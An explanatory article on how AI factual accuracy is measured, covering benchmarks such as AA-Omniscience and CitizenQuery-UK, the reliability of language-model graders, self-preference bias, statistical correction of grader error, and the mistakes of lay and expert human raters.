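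*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used an automated agent built on GPT-5, instead of people, to write its questions. Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The agent drew facts from authoritative sources, wrote questions about them, and revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer would fit. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the question tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

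An agent can refresh a test much faster than human writers can. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 may favor related models if the wording suits them. They published only 10% of the questions because developers could quickly make the full set useless by training on it.

Under the instructions, the model should give just the answer, and admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. A grader then chooses one of four verdicts. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

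Rules for near misses were still difficult to write. The grader's instructions treat "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. They also accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres, on the grounds that the question already specifies the unit. In SimpleQA Verified, the same example has a stated range of 1.72 to 1.74.

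Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, and let n be their total. The three main figures are:

accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

GPT-5 at its high-effort setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 61% of questions that GPT-5 didn't get right, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, rather than 81% (0.81 × 61% ≈ 49%). Out of 6,000 questions, it got about 2,340 right and 2,965 wrong, and the other 695 or so were partially correct or not attempted. Its index was about 39 − 49, or −10.

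The same arithmetic works for other models in the launch results. The wrong-answer column and the last two indices below are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
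| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still ranked above it. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest a later version might deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point. The instructions given to the model also omit the size of the penalty.

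A less obvious flaw is that the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to the 30 it skipped, it gets 80 right and the same 20 wrong, and its rate becomes 20 out of 20, or 100%.

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed saturated questions and the old public ones, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or erroneous. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the methodology page. Models scored 2 points lower on it on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has since overtaken it. The results page lists Fable with 67 points on the Net Score, as the index is now called, and an accuracy of 79%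 at its maximum effort setting.

The change of version made the test slightly harder on average, so it can't explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 67. Fable's two figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, compared with 31% for the leader a year earlier on the older set. But those errors make up about 57% of the questions Fable doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates on the page, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers few correctly.

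### Government advice as a stored reference

Questions with one-word answers leave out much of what people ask chatbots. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built CitizenQuery-UK, a test of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, covering subjects such as benefits, taxes and childcare. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model used each page to write questions that people of various ages, incomes and levels of education might ask, in a style based on posts from forums such as Reddit. It also wrote the expected answers, which average about 500 characters. Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, and the team adjusted its instructions to Qwen partly in response.

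Majithia and colleagues chose stored answers over the pages themselves because a single government page often gives different rules for different readers. A grader working from the page would first have to decide which rules applied. With a stored answer, Qwen has already made that decision, and the method relies on it being correct. Human reviewers checked less than half a percent of the pairs.

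To mark a reply, a small language model splits it into separate claims and checks each against the facts in the stored answer. If S of the reply's J claims have support and the stored answer contains K facts, then:

precision = S / J

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the two. Anything the stored answer leaves out counts against precision, even if it is true.

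Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies contained an average of 16.6 more claims than the stored answers, yet it had the highest mean score of the 11 models, 0.87. If each fact could support only one claim, a reply with 27 claims, checked against 10 facts, could have a precision of at most 37% and a score of at most 0.54. The grader must often have accepted several claims based on one fact, or accepted claims that the stored answer doesn't contain. The formula lets one fact support several claims because it counts supported claims, not the facts they cover. A reply that repeated one correct fact K times would get full marks, even if it omitted the condition that made the user ineligible.

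Typical scores were high, but there were many failures. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81, which indicates that most replies were close to perfect and a minority were very poor. The models almost never declined to answer. Without examples in the instructions, the highest abstention rate was 1.4%, and the detector wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary answers as abstentions. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, concluded that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions of this kind.

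### From test scores to everyday use

GPT-5's 49% comes from questions chosen to be hard, so it is not the chance that its next answer will be false. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on many models to check that they were hard enough. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA Verified also favor questions that some model failed. Adding a few hundred easy questions would have raised the scores. Measuring an everyday error rate requires a sample of the questions people actually ask, answered with whatever search tools their chatbot has. CitizenQuery-UK imitates the style of real questions, but its mix of subjects follows the layout of a website rather than the needs of the site's users.

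When a reply goes beyond the direct answer, Haas and colleagues tell their grader to ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference. In one of their examples, a model correctly names the governor of Assam in early 1949 and adds the dates he took and left office, which do not affect the grade. The rule makes grading more consistent, but it also makes a high SimpleQA score weak evidence of how accurate a full paragraph would be.

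Stored answers can also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expect changes to gov.uk to make theirs outdated almost as soon as they release them, and are developing a way to issue regular updates. Until an update arrives, a model that gives the new rule scores lower than one that repeats the old rule. Including a date in the question, as in the one about visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, helps keep the stored answer correct. But a test made up entirely of such questions can't show whether a model knows that this year's rules have changed.

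### Right once or right every time

Running a test once also does not show how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each score 90%. The first always fails the same 10% of questions, while the second has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If each model tries every question four times, the first gets 90% of them right all four times and the second only 66%, though the second gets nearly every question right at least once. A user could learn to avoid the first model's weak subjects but could not predict the second model's mistakes.

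Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on several models and found that the index hardly changed, so they ran it only once for the published results. That is reasonable for ranking models, but both imagined models would also have nearly constant totals. More repeats don't solve the problem if the tester only averages them. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of attempts at each AA-LCR-25 question from 10 to 25, the average margin of error shrank from 4.7 points to 2.6. This gave a better estimate of average accuracy but didn't measure how many questions a model got right every time.

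*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time, and given several attempts they could solve every family. When success was required across repeated attempts and related variants, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

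These questions are not typical either. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may not carry over to factual questions like SimpleQA's. But the same method would work for factual questions too, since it requires only a stored answer, a few rewordings of each question and a count of the questions a model never gets wrong.

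## How well automatic graders match human verdicts

The tests in the previous section produce far more answers than people can mark, so most use a language model as the grader. The grader usually receives written instructions, the question and the answer, and often a reference answer as well. It may write out some reasoning before giving a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. To validate a grader, researchers have people mark a sample of the same answers and measure how often the verdicts agree. Jackson and colleagues chose the grader for AA-Omniscience this way, taking the candidate that best matched manual grading.

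### From exact matching to prompted models

The simplest automatic grader checks whether an answer is identical to the reference. This works for single names and numbers but rejects "in 1931" when the reference is "1931". TruthfulQA requires full-sentence answers, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a mid-sized GPT-3 model to label answers true or false and called the result GPT-judge. They trained it on about 6,900 of their own true and false reference answers and about 15,500 model answers that they had marked by hand. GPT-judge is not given a reference when it grades, but its training data included answers to the test's own questions. Its results are therefore evidence only of how well it grades new answers to those questions.

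GPT-judge agreed with the human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training. It agreed on 89.5% of answers from the person who served as the human baseline, which is worse than a program that called every answer true would have done, because 94% of that person's answers were true. Balanced accuracy keeps such a program from scoring well by averaging the share of true answers that a grader accepts and the share of false answers that it rejects. A program that accepts every answer would score 50%.

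Later models could grade from written instructions, without special training. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong graders agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of general chat tasks. But people may prefer an answer for its style, so this is weak evidence that graders can recognise true answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that the marks a model gave on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human assessments.

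### Grading with and without a reference

A grader with a reference only has to decide whether two texts give the same answer, while a grader without one has to recall the answer or work it out. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader's balanced accuracy on the same 500 test pairs was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage comes from the test itself, because a correct answer in such a test repeats the reference. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference may even lead the grader to flag correct sentences. The study found signs of this in 310 summaries, but the effect was statistically significant under only one of its two scoring methods.

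*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the grader can't answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the year it begins. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, with reference answers written by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of these 40 answers, which were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

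Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as graders. Since the graders had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could compare each grader's verdicts on questions it had got right with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

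| Task | GPT-4o's own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose between two answers | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark a single answer | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark a single answer | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts without a reference were only a little better than chance, and using its own answer as the reference did not help. A human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement with human verdicts. Microsoft's Phi-4 gained even more on the pairwise task, where its agreement rose from −0.08 to 0.75. A small model with human references could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

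These figures probably overstate how well the graders perform, because the researchers excluded the 14% of answers on which the raters reached no clear verdict. Each pair also contained one right and one wrong answer, which made choosing easier. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could answer more of these questions. The difficulty remains for tests of the newest models, because the people who build those tests look for questions that the best available graders can't answer.

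The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' average kappa was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, verified by people. It was 0.69 with human-written references, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.46 with no reference. References that people had deliberately made wrong lowered kappa to 0.21, while a reference taken from an unrelated question left it at 0.50. Krumdick and colleagues therefore advise test builders to have people check every reference, even if a model writes it.

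### When the grader disagrees with the reference

Wrong references usually led these graders to reject right answers, but occasionally a grader accepted a right answer despite the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well graders follow a reference that contradicts what they have learned. The researchers replaced the original reference with a false one and supplied two answers, one matching each reference. The grader was supposed to mark both answers by the false reference.

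On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when each reference answer was replaced with one chosen at random from other questions with the same type of answer. GPT-4o seems mostly to have rejected both the original answer and the replacement, since a grader that did so every time would have scored 50%. A grader that ignored the reference and judged answers by whether they were true would have scored close to zero. Across the 13 graders, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the replacement.

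When the replacement instead agreed with the grader's own mistaken belief, the losses almost disappeared. This suggests the graders could compare two answers well enough, but their own beliefs interfered. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. But the choice of grader matters a great deal. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, while a version of the same size without that reasoning fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

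Random replacements are often absurd, so a grader might reasonably treat them as mistakes. With plausible false references, GPT-4o's score still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. In an ordinary test the reference is usually true, and the risk is that the grader's own information is false or out of date. Tests like SimpleQA make this more likely because their builders favor questions that leading models get wrong. A grader that makes the same mistake as those models may reject a correct answer even when given the reference.

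### Recognising facts and recalling them

A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to verify the original facts faded more slowly than their ability to produce them. When the researchers trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but often accepted both versions as true. Without a dated reference, a grader with this flaw could pass an answer that is years out of date.

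Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both or neither about 27% of the time, which leaves the disagreement unresolved. More reasoning did not improve verification overall, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

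These results don't necessarily contradict *No Free Labels*, because the 80% and 88% include the half of the games whose scores GPT 5.4 could recall. If it verified those perfectly, it must have accepted 60% of right scores and rejected 76% of wrong ones in the other half. With equal numbers of right and wrong scores, that gives a kappa of 0.36, close to GPT-4o's 0.30 on pairs of answers to questions it couldn't answer. The two tasks are very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that recognition helps a grader somewhat, but not enough to replace a reference.

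### Model agents and human crowds

Graders can also work from evidence. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Costabile, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compared small language models with a crowd of ordinary people. The researchers created 50 agents, each a model instructed to play a person of a given age, education and political leaning. Ten agents judged each of 70 political and social statements from 2022, and the researchers compared their average rating with the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

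| Crowd | Correct, true or false | Correct, six-point scale | Agreement within the crowd, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 agents | 67 of 70 | 41 of 70 | 0.88 |
| Mistral agents | 63 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 agents | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.93 |
| People | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.15 |

Costabile and colleagues conclude that agents outperform people. But Llama beat the human crowd by only five statements on the true-or-false scale, which could be chance, and Gemma tied with the crowd. The agents also chose from web pages that the people in the original experiment had found, and read summaries of those pages by GPT-4o, a much larger model. The comparison therefore shows that small models can judge a statement about as well as a crowd once someone else has found the evidence.

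The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. The human raters often disagreed with one another, yet their average was as accurate as Gemma's. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, but ten copies of one model are likely to repeat the same one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an earlier study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

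Different models often make the same grading mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by one grader on answers about health. Three language models repeated 55.8% of these errors, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, takes the median score from three developers' models. This limits the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient grader but can't correct an error that two of them share. The test also has the graders mark the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an essay that only repeats the facts. These controls can expose a grader that rewards fluent but irrelevant text, but they can't show how well it marks an ordinary essay with one subtle mistake.

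### Why models favor their own answers

A model is a poor choice to grade its own work if its copies make similar errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, graders accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The gap was largest when the grader had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller when it had a human reference.

A comment on a forum post about an earlier study, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, suggests that self-preference arises because a model grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the results, and two copies of the same model tend to answer alike. If so, self-preference does little harm when the model is right but makes the grader more likely to accept its mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* takes another explanation from later work, that models favor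 text that is familiar to them, whichever model wrote it. A test builder would then have to avoid graders related to the model being tested, as well as the model itself.

Self-preference matters because even the newest models produce work with plenty of faults that a biased grader could overlook. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The test concerns the quality of whole pieces of work more than the truth of single answers.

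### Correcting a score for grader error

An automatic grader can agree closely with human raters and still be biased in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers.

| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The automatic grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but the error rate was 37.9% according to the grader and 28.0% according to the raters. The grader caught 97% of the answers the raters judged wrong, but it also flagged 15% of those they judged right, some because they lacked detail even though they were consistent with the facts.

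The size of the distortion depends on how many answers are wrong. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The grader then reports an error rate of

r = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of those and flags 4% of right answers. In 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 38 of the 950 right ones, so it reports 7.8%. Nearly half of the answers it flags are right. The same grader gives these results at other error rates:

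| True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 19.2% |
| 40% | 34.4% |

If a developer reduced a model's true error rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 7.8% to 4.8%. The grader would still rank two models correctly on average if it caught the same share of errors (s) and wrongly flagged the same share of correct answers (f) for both. Self-preference violates this condition. If the grader catches only 60% of the errors in its own answers and its true error rate is 5%, its reported rate is 6.8%, so it looks better than an equally accurate rival with a reported rate of 7.8%.

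Solving the equation for e gives the correction:

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) is 0.05, the true error rate. But the grader's verdicts alone aren't enough to calculate s or f, because a perfect grader would also report 7.8% if the model were wrong 7.8% of the time. To tell these cases apart, people have to mark a sample that includes both flagged and accepted answers.

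The sample also has to be large enough. If people mark 200 random answers, they will find about ten wrong ones, too few to measure s well. An error in f matters even more when wrong answers are rare. With about eight false flags among 190 right answers, the true value of f could easily be 2% or 6%. The corrected error rate would then be 7.4% or 2.4%, too wide a range for most comparisons between models. Raters' time is better spent checking flagged answers at a higher rate than accepted ones. In this example, the flagged answers are 8% of the total and contain 80% of the errors. The researchers must then weight the two groups by their true sizes.

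*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimate of a model's performance. It reports that most existing pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes, such as combining several instructions. Its method lets the grader's error rates differ between groups of answers, because a grader validated on short factual answers may do much worse on legal ones. The correction removes only the difference between the grader and the raters, so any mistakes by the raters remain in the final score.

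## What lay and expert raters get right and wrong

Researchers validate automatic graders against human verdicts, but human raters make mistakes too. Measuring those mistakes is difficult because someone has to know the answer better than the rater does. Some studies compare raters' verdicts with those of people who took more care, and others mix in claims whose answers the researchers already know.

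### Confident wording hides errors

By 2023, the usual way to evaluate free-form answers was to ask crowdworkers, people paid per task online, for one overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what affects that score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

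The researchers then varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write as if they were very knowledgeable or as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for errors in the answers. The researchers also carefully marked a sample themselves.

| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
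|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers marked 300 answers across five sets of instructions (two of which varied the complexity of the language), so each figure in the last column is based on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer chances to contain mistakes. But the crowdworkers' figures come from many more answers, and they moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

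These raters had the means to check the answers but not much time. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Their overall impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. They rated answers to a different request as less factual, although they were told to judge factuality regardless of the request.

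Model graders, like crowdworkers, can favour answers that sound more confident. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more confident. With ordinary grading instructions, verdicts shifted towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Another grading procedure reduced the shift to 2 points or less.

### What experts look for

Experts usually get more time than lay raters. In 2023, Xu and colleagues hired specialists with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, comparing two long answers and explaining their choice in a paragraph. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts were also twice as likely to base their decision on completeness, while crowdworkers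 more often preferred an answer for being concise or specific.

The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, so some of the difference may come from the task. But the crowdworkers generally judged factuality by checking whether a statement appeared in the documents supplied with the answer, and those documents covered only part of the answer. An expert could also notice a false statement that the documents didn't mention, such as the claim that blood thinners break up clots.

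Experts still disagreed about which answer was better. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. It couldn't be measured in the other three fields, which had only one expert each. Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a failure, because a reader may reasonably prefer a complete answer to a clear one. For both experts and crowdworkers, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow, so even an expert's preference is weak evidence of which answer is true.

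### Specialists and hidden claims

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked experts the narrower question of whether a claim is true. The claims came from "deep research" reports, which AI systems write after searching the web. These reports can contain hundreds of statements about specialist literature. The researchers recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would check.

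Each student wrote six research questions, which the researchers gave to three AI systems. From the six reports, the student chose the three they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The researchers then selected about 40 claims per report, favoring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a whole sentence. It counted as supported only if the wider literature backed every part of it, and as unsupported if any part was contradicted or unresolved.

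Of the 621 claims in the final test set, 143 were hidden checks with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. Planting an error is much easier than checking an ordinary claim, because the person who does it only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false. The other 23 were narrow claims that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The students knew that some claims were hidden checks and that they had to pass them to get full pay, but they didn't know which claims these were.

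Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. Earlier trials within the research team suggest why the task was hard. A difficult claim could take hours, attention faded during long sessions, and even a small change of subject slowed people down and caused more mistakes. For instance, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models struggled with a report about language models that retrieve documents.

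### Letting a model dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which treats the stored verdicts as open to revision:

1. Experts give each claim a verdict and a reason, which together form the initial version of the test.
2. A model, called the challenger, checks every claim and gives its own verdict and reason.
3. Where the challenger disagrees with the stored verdict, it submits its evidence.
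4. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares the two reasons and accepts the challenge only if the new reason is stronger.
5. Accepted challenges replace the stored verdicts and reasons, producing a new version of the test.
6. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

The order matters because a model's correct answer can be used to correct a wrong reference before anyone scores the model. A new challenger can then restart the process from step 2.

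The students served as auditors and faced three successively stronger challengers. The researchers told them that both the model's verdicts and their own contained mistakes. The second and third challengers used DeepFact-Eval, a checker which the researchers built to read whole documents and generate follow-up questions about them.

| Round | Challenger | Students' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
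| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The later rounds needed less work because there were fewer disputes. The number of claims needing an expert fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and finally 182. The three audits together took about a third of the experts' time. In a simulation, accuracy improved more slowly when the auditors reviewed fewer disputes. It reached 76.2% after the last round when they saw a random quarter of the disputes, and 89.5% when they saw three quarters.

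### Judgment or deference?

In the first audit, the students did better than they would have by accepting every answer the challenger proposed. The challenger was right about 104 of the 143 hidden claims, so copying it would have raised their accuracy to only 73%, but they reached 80.4%. They accepted the challenger's correction on 32 of the 40 claims where it was right and they had been wrong, and gave way on only four of the 23 where they had been right and it was wrong.

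That breakdown covers only the weakest challenger. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it may give more convincing reasons for them, and an auditor who has seen many disputes settled in its favor may stop looking closely. The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% also reflects both the model's evidence and a second, third and fourth look at the same claims. Comparing the students with a group that rechecked its own doubtful verdicts without a model would separate the two effects.

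Human expertise may matter less in the auditor's role than in the first round. When Huang and colleagues replaced the students with models, a model auditing another model's verdicts did better than the audited model did alone, even when the auditor was the weaker model. They conclude that an auditor is limited mainly by the available evidence. If neither side has found the paper that settles a question, comparing their reasons carefully won't reveal the answer.

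### What the accuracy figures hide

The mix of hidden claims makes both headline figures hard to interpret. Since 120 of the 143 claims were planted errors, a rater who marked everything "unsupported" would have scored 84%, far above the students' 60.8% and above their score after the first audit. The 60.8% also doesn't show how many of the planted errors the students caught, which could be anywhere from 64 (53%), if they accepted all 23 supported claims, to 87 (73%), if they rejected all 23.

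Without the planted errors, the reports had nearly the opposite mix, with 27% of claims classed as unsupported in the final verdicts. On that mix, a rater who catches 53% of false claims and accepts every true one would be right about 87% of the time, while one who catches 73% of false claims and rejects every true one would be right about 20% of the time. Both patterns are consistent with 60.8% accuracy on the hidden claims, though the second is implausible for a specialist. The study therefore shows that experts miss many planted errors, but leaves their accuracy on a typical report uncertain.

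The final 90.9% is similarly ambiguous. The students got 13 claims wrong, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%), a large improvement. But all 13 mistakes could have been rejections of the 23 supported claims. Because most of the claims contained errors, anyone who became more suspicious over the rounds would have scored higher. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims would remove the ambiguity without any new data.

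Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. It helps that Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes they had seen deep research systems make. However, the supported claims were narrow and carried a citation, while real reports also draw broad conclusions from many papers. The hidden checks therefore provide little evidence about whether an expert would wrongly reject a true broad conclusion.

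### When older expert labels are wrong

Huang and colleagues also used their checker to look for mistakes in older tests. One, SciFact, labels scientific claims using paper abstracts. The checker's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels, and in 12 of those cases the abstract did not justify the label. For example, SciFact listed "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of that gene, but described a rare variant that was more frequent among the cancer patients.

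In ExpertQA, a set of model answers labeled by specialists, new experts re-marked 30 disputed sentences without seeing either earlier verdict and sided with the checker on 28. The experts could use language models as well as search engines, so some of their verdicts may have been influenced by the kind of system they were assessing.

Rechecking only the claims on which the checker and the original raters disagreed can raise the checker's score but never lower it. After the review, its estimated accuracy on SciFact rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. The review would have missed any claim about which both made the same mistake. A fair estimate would also require rechecking a sample of the claims on which they agreed.

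### Physicians and written criteria

Another way to make expert judgment more consistent is to have experts write a rubric in advance, listing what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large test of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

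To check the grader, physicians also judged whether individual answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 cases, most of which had two raters. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, which would give about 65% agreement by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.36.

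GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' grades about as well as the physicians' grades matched one another. On a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, while the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and no medical specialty clearly stood out from the rest. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Better-written cases should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of it. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how much of the rest came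 from individual physicians being inconsistent.

Experts also differ over what belongs in a rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same patient encounters, and the researchers used each rubric to rank ten AI outputs. The median correlation between the rankings was about 0.4, meaning two clinicians' rubrics put roughly 70% of the pairs of outputs in the same order. The clinicians' rubrics agreed slightly better with rubrics written by a language model than with one another.

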